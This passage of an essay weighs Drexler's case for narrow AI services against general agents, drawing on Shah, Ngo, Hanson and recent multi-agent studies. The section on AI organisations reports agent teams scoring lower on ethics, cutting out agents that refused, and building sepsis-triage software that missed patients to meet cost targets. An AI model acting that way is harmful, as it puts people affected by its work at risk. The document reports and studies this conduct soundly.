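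Shah doubts that this fully answers the fear, because a system with writable memory might learn to plan over longer periods than its training covered. Drexler warns in his report that services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he doesn't claim that services would make AI safe. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), he takes it for granted that concerns about such agents are important.

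### The case for a single system

Shah expects services to come first, because hand-structured systems need less computing and tend to be available sooner. But he thinks a single broad agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. He bases this on the record of end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output. This approach had already beaten structured systems in computer vision and language processing, and he thought the same was happening in robotics.

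Suppose a company wants to find angry callers. A structured system might transcribe each call and then judge the transcript, but the transcript leaves out the tone of voice, so the second stage can't use it. A network trained end to end on recordings can learn to keep any information that helps it detect anger, including tone.

In a later discussion, Shah distinguished general building blocks from general systems. On his reading of the proposal, a system that understands the world broadly but only performs surgery would be a worse investment than one made for surgery. But general components can still be useful. Google Translate replaced specialised software that first analysed grammar with neural networks, a very general method, yet it remained a translation service.

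This distinction weakens his objection somewhat. Drexler also thinks end-to-end training is compatible with services, so a developer could train each service that way. The objection then works only if training across many tasks beats training on each task separately. Evidence on that is mixed for both languages and biology.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. He gives the example of writing the post itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. Ngo accepts that an advanced system might contain distinct parts. But he objects to requiring that people define those parts, or even understand how they connect, because he expects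 connections that a system learns for itself to work better.

He also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their work. If many services need similar faculties, merging the services is probably more efficient. A merged system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also save its owner from training a new service for each new task. Such a system would be the kind of general agent that Drexler hoped to make unnecessary.

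Finally, a person or a system has to combine the services. Ngo thinks that combining them for arbitrary new tasks would take broad knowledge and long-term planning, so the system in charge could be dangerous even if every service under it was limited. Drexler could answer that limited services would also do the combining, but that again raises the question of whether that work can be divided among them.

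### Hanson's reply from the economics of firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson connects this question to an old argument about how large firms would grow. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a main monopolist in each industry, and then a few giant firms running everything. Most scholars now doubt that firms would grow so large, even without regulation.

Economists explain a firm's size partly by which jobs it does itself and which it pays others to do. A firm tends to do a job itself when the job has to fit closely with its central decisions or is hard to write a useful contract for. Otherwise, Hanson says, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He thinks people who expect one unified AI are making the same mistake as those who overestimated how easy it would be to run huge firms or build huge programs without much structure. Even the best machine-learning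 systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and he expects broader systems to need more.

Hanson and Ngo agree more than they first appear to. Hanson's theory implies that one system should handle a job like Ngo's essay, because every part has to fit with the rest. They disagree about how common such jobs are, which the theory can't settle.

Firms are also an imperfect guide to models. Large firms suffer because employees shirk, managers lack information and departments pursue their own interests. A model that learns law as well as medicine doesn't develop these problems. Its breadth causes interference and raises the cost of inference, but developers have found ways to reduce both. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for companies and teams of agents than for what a single model should learn.

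### Narrow engines as tools

General models now routinely use narrow engines. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the engine and adds the result to the text the model is working from. A model helping a chess player can send a position to Stockfish, a chess program, and explain the recommended move in plain English. A model helping a biologist can send a protein's sequence to a structure predictor, check the prediction's confidence score, and suggest the next experiment.

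Handing over the work is easy in both cases because the engine needs little information. A chess position fits on one line, and a move takes a few characters. A protein sequence is a string of letters. Ngo's essay is at the other extreme, since anyone who took over the writing halfway through would need nearly everything he had read and thought. Narrow engines should therefore last longest where a short request requires a lot of difficult calculation.

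Tool use supports Drexler's claim that a system can be very capable without having every ability inside it. His report also suggests that giving a system an outside tool can limit what it develops internally. For example, a model that can call Stockfish has little need to become a chess master. But Ngo was right that something with broad knowledge would have to choose the tools and interpret the results, and in these examples a general model does both.

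General models can make tools as well. If a general model writes a small program to sort a firm's invoices, it has acted as Drexler's service for creating services, and the firm can then run that narrow program for almost nothing. The general model may also receive more of the firm's spending, because the firm pays for the model's tokens while many of the engines it calls are free.

### Teams made from one model

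Developers also build teams in which one agent manages, several write code and another reviews it. These agents are often copies of a single model, specialised by their instructions, tools and documents rather than by their weights.

Copies of one model have the same skills, so a team of them has no more expertise than a single copy. The team's advantages are that the copies can work at the same time, each can concentrate on fewer documents, and the owner can give only one of them access to the payment system.

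The roles resemble Drexler's services because each has a limited job. Their shared weights fit Ngo's prediction that services needing the same faculties would merge, and Shah's idea of a general building block used in many narrow systems. Drexler expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, but developers have built models that handle both, presumably because both require reading, reasoning and following instructions.

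These teams may not need more than one agent. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, had one agent play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. On tests of programming, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, it did about as well as teams built from the same model, and cost less.

The saving comes from reading less. Suppose five agents work in turn on a 10,000-token brief, each adds 1,000 tokens, and each reads everything written so far. Separate agents read 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 tokens, or 60,000 in total. One agent that keeps its earlier calculations processes only 14,000 tokens, made up of the brief and the 4,000 tokens added before the last step. The saving disappears if the agents need entirely different documents, or if their provider can already reuse calculations between them. One agent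 also has to perform the roles one after another, which may be too slow. Xu and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so their result may not hold for the long jobs that agents do now.

Copies of a model can also fail because they make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose between two resources, one that could finish six jobs and one that could finish two. A group could finish all eight jobs only if its agents split between the two. When every agent in a group saw the same number, none of the 24 groups running a model called Sol finished all eight jobs, and 17 sent every request to the larger resource. When each agent saw a different number, nine groups finished all eight, although the overall share of requests going to the larger resource hardly changed.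 Differences between agents can therefore help even when no agent is better informed, and this is a modest argument for mixing models from different developers.

### When dividing the work helps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions, and a similar total amount of computing. In some teams a central agent directed the others, in some the members debated as equals, and some did both. In the simplest teams, the members worked separately and software combined their answers. The table shows average success rates on four of the six sets of tasks, with changes relative to the single agent.

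| Task | One agent | Best type of team | Change with the best type | Change with the worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can study regulation while another reads company filings and a third combines what they find. The Minecraft tasks, however, have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, although the first two jobs didn't need separate agents. The messages between them used up computing that the team needed for the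 task.

On fixing real software, every type of team did slightly worse than one agent, though this test had only 20 problems.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that continues to hold, better general models will make teams less useful for today's work, though people may give teams harder work. The office tasks were an exception, since the best team improved on a single agent that already scored 63%. The strongest models in the study were from the GPT-5 generation, and the statistical model behind the 45% figure explains little more than a third of the variation in results. Firms may also pay for extra computing so that a team can finish sooner, a benefit that comparisons at equal computing leave out.

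### Who looks after the whole job?

Dividing work among agents can change which goals the work serves, as well as its quality. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations of agents on ten consulting projects and two software projects. The organisations scored higher on business goals but lower on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the ethical gap on the consulting projects was 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. When some agents in an organisation refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and carried on.

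In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

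The instructions asked for software that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases would cost at least $108,000, and sending the other 73 patients home would cost $36,500, for an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

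With all five Claude models tested, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But the gap doesn't reliably grow with capability. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

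In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the cases. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points. These behaviours explained the news task results less well.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. All the models came from one developer, and the impossible targets made the gap easy to see. A team with achievable targets might do much better.

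These results complicate Drexler's case for safety. He wanted systems with limited jobs partly so that none would pursue broad goals. But when every agent keeps to its own job, there may be no one checking whether the whole system is harming people. The remedy was to give one agent, the safety lead, wider responsibility, which makes it a little more like the overseer that Ngo worried about. The safety lead still had a definite project to finish, so its aims were far from unlimited.

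### When each person has a separate agent

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people but have to share something. They compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could send messages. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them were:

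| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts about each patient arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

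In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger groups had more trouble sharing the computing budget. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. In the meal and trip setting, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Preventing agents from ordering while they had unread messages made 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeed, compared with 46% from simply running them again.

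Better instructions helped even more at the clinic. Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all 24 scenarios, ahead of the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator apparently kept its original instructions, so this isn't a fair comparison. But the teams' improvement shows that much of their coordination problems came from poor procedures that a designer can fix.

Every agent in a team had the same abilities, so the experiment measures the loss from dividing customers between agents but not the benefits of expertise. Specialists would have had to be far better to make up for that loss in the computing-budget setting, but a small advantage might have been enough at the clinic with good instructions.

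### Cheaper search, bargaining and contracts

Companies that combine their services also have to find each other, agree on a price and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Economists call the resulting expenses transaction costs. In 1937 Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist, arguing that directing employees can be cheaper than arranging every job through the market.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, read every review, negotiate for months without getting impatient, and monitor whether the supplier delivers. It could also interview and test other agents before hiring one.

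Suppose an exporter's general model can work out customs duties, but a specialised service that keeps tested rules for every country would save $3 per shipment. If an employee paid $60 an hour needs an hour to find the service, try it and agree terms, the exporter needs 20 shipments to recover the cost of switching. If an agent can do all this for 60 cents, the first shipment more than covers the cost. The exporter may then switch even if its general model can do the work well, because the service's provider spreads the cost of maintaining the rules over thousands of customers.

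Lower transaction costs therefore favour specialisation, as lower coordination costs do in Becker and Murphy's model. AI can also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm, so firms could become larger or smaller, and the specialists may belong to one company or to hundreds.

Shahidi and colleagues expect both broad and specialised agents to find customers. A broad agent can remember what its owner likes and compare offers across many markets. A specialised one can have better tools and safeguards for a single field, such as tax. The two could easily work together, with a broad agent buying and specialised ones selling. But a shop or travel site may require customers to use its own agent, which could steer them towards the products the business most wants to sell.

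The results of Paliskara and colleagues suggest that bargaining between agents is still unreliable and takes a lot of compute. The agents wasted much of a shared budget even though they could talk to one another. Running a team of Opus 5 agents through one scenario took about 46 million tokens on average. Prices might have helped, since an agent with an urgent job could have paid the others to wait, but the agents in the experiment had no money.

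Requests that are easy to send can also burden whoever receives them. Shahidi and colleagues report that many employers now get several times as many job applications as in previous years, partly because AI makes each one so easy to write, and this makes it harder to pick the right person. Suppliers could have the same problem if every customer's agent asks a thousand of them for a quote. One answer is to charge for each request, as the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites do when AI agents visit. A small fee would discourage pointless requests, but it would also bring back part of the search cost that the agents had removed.
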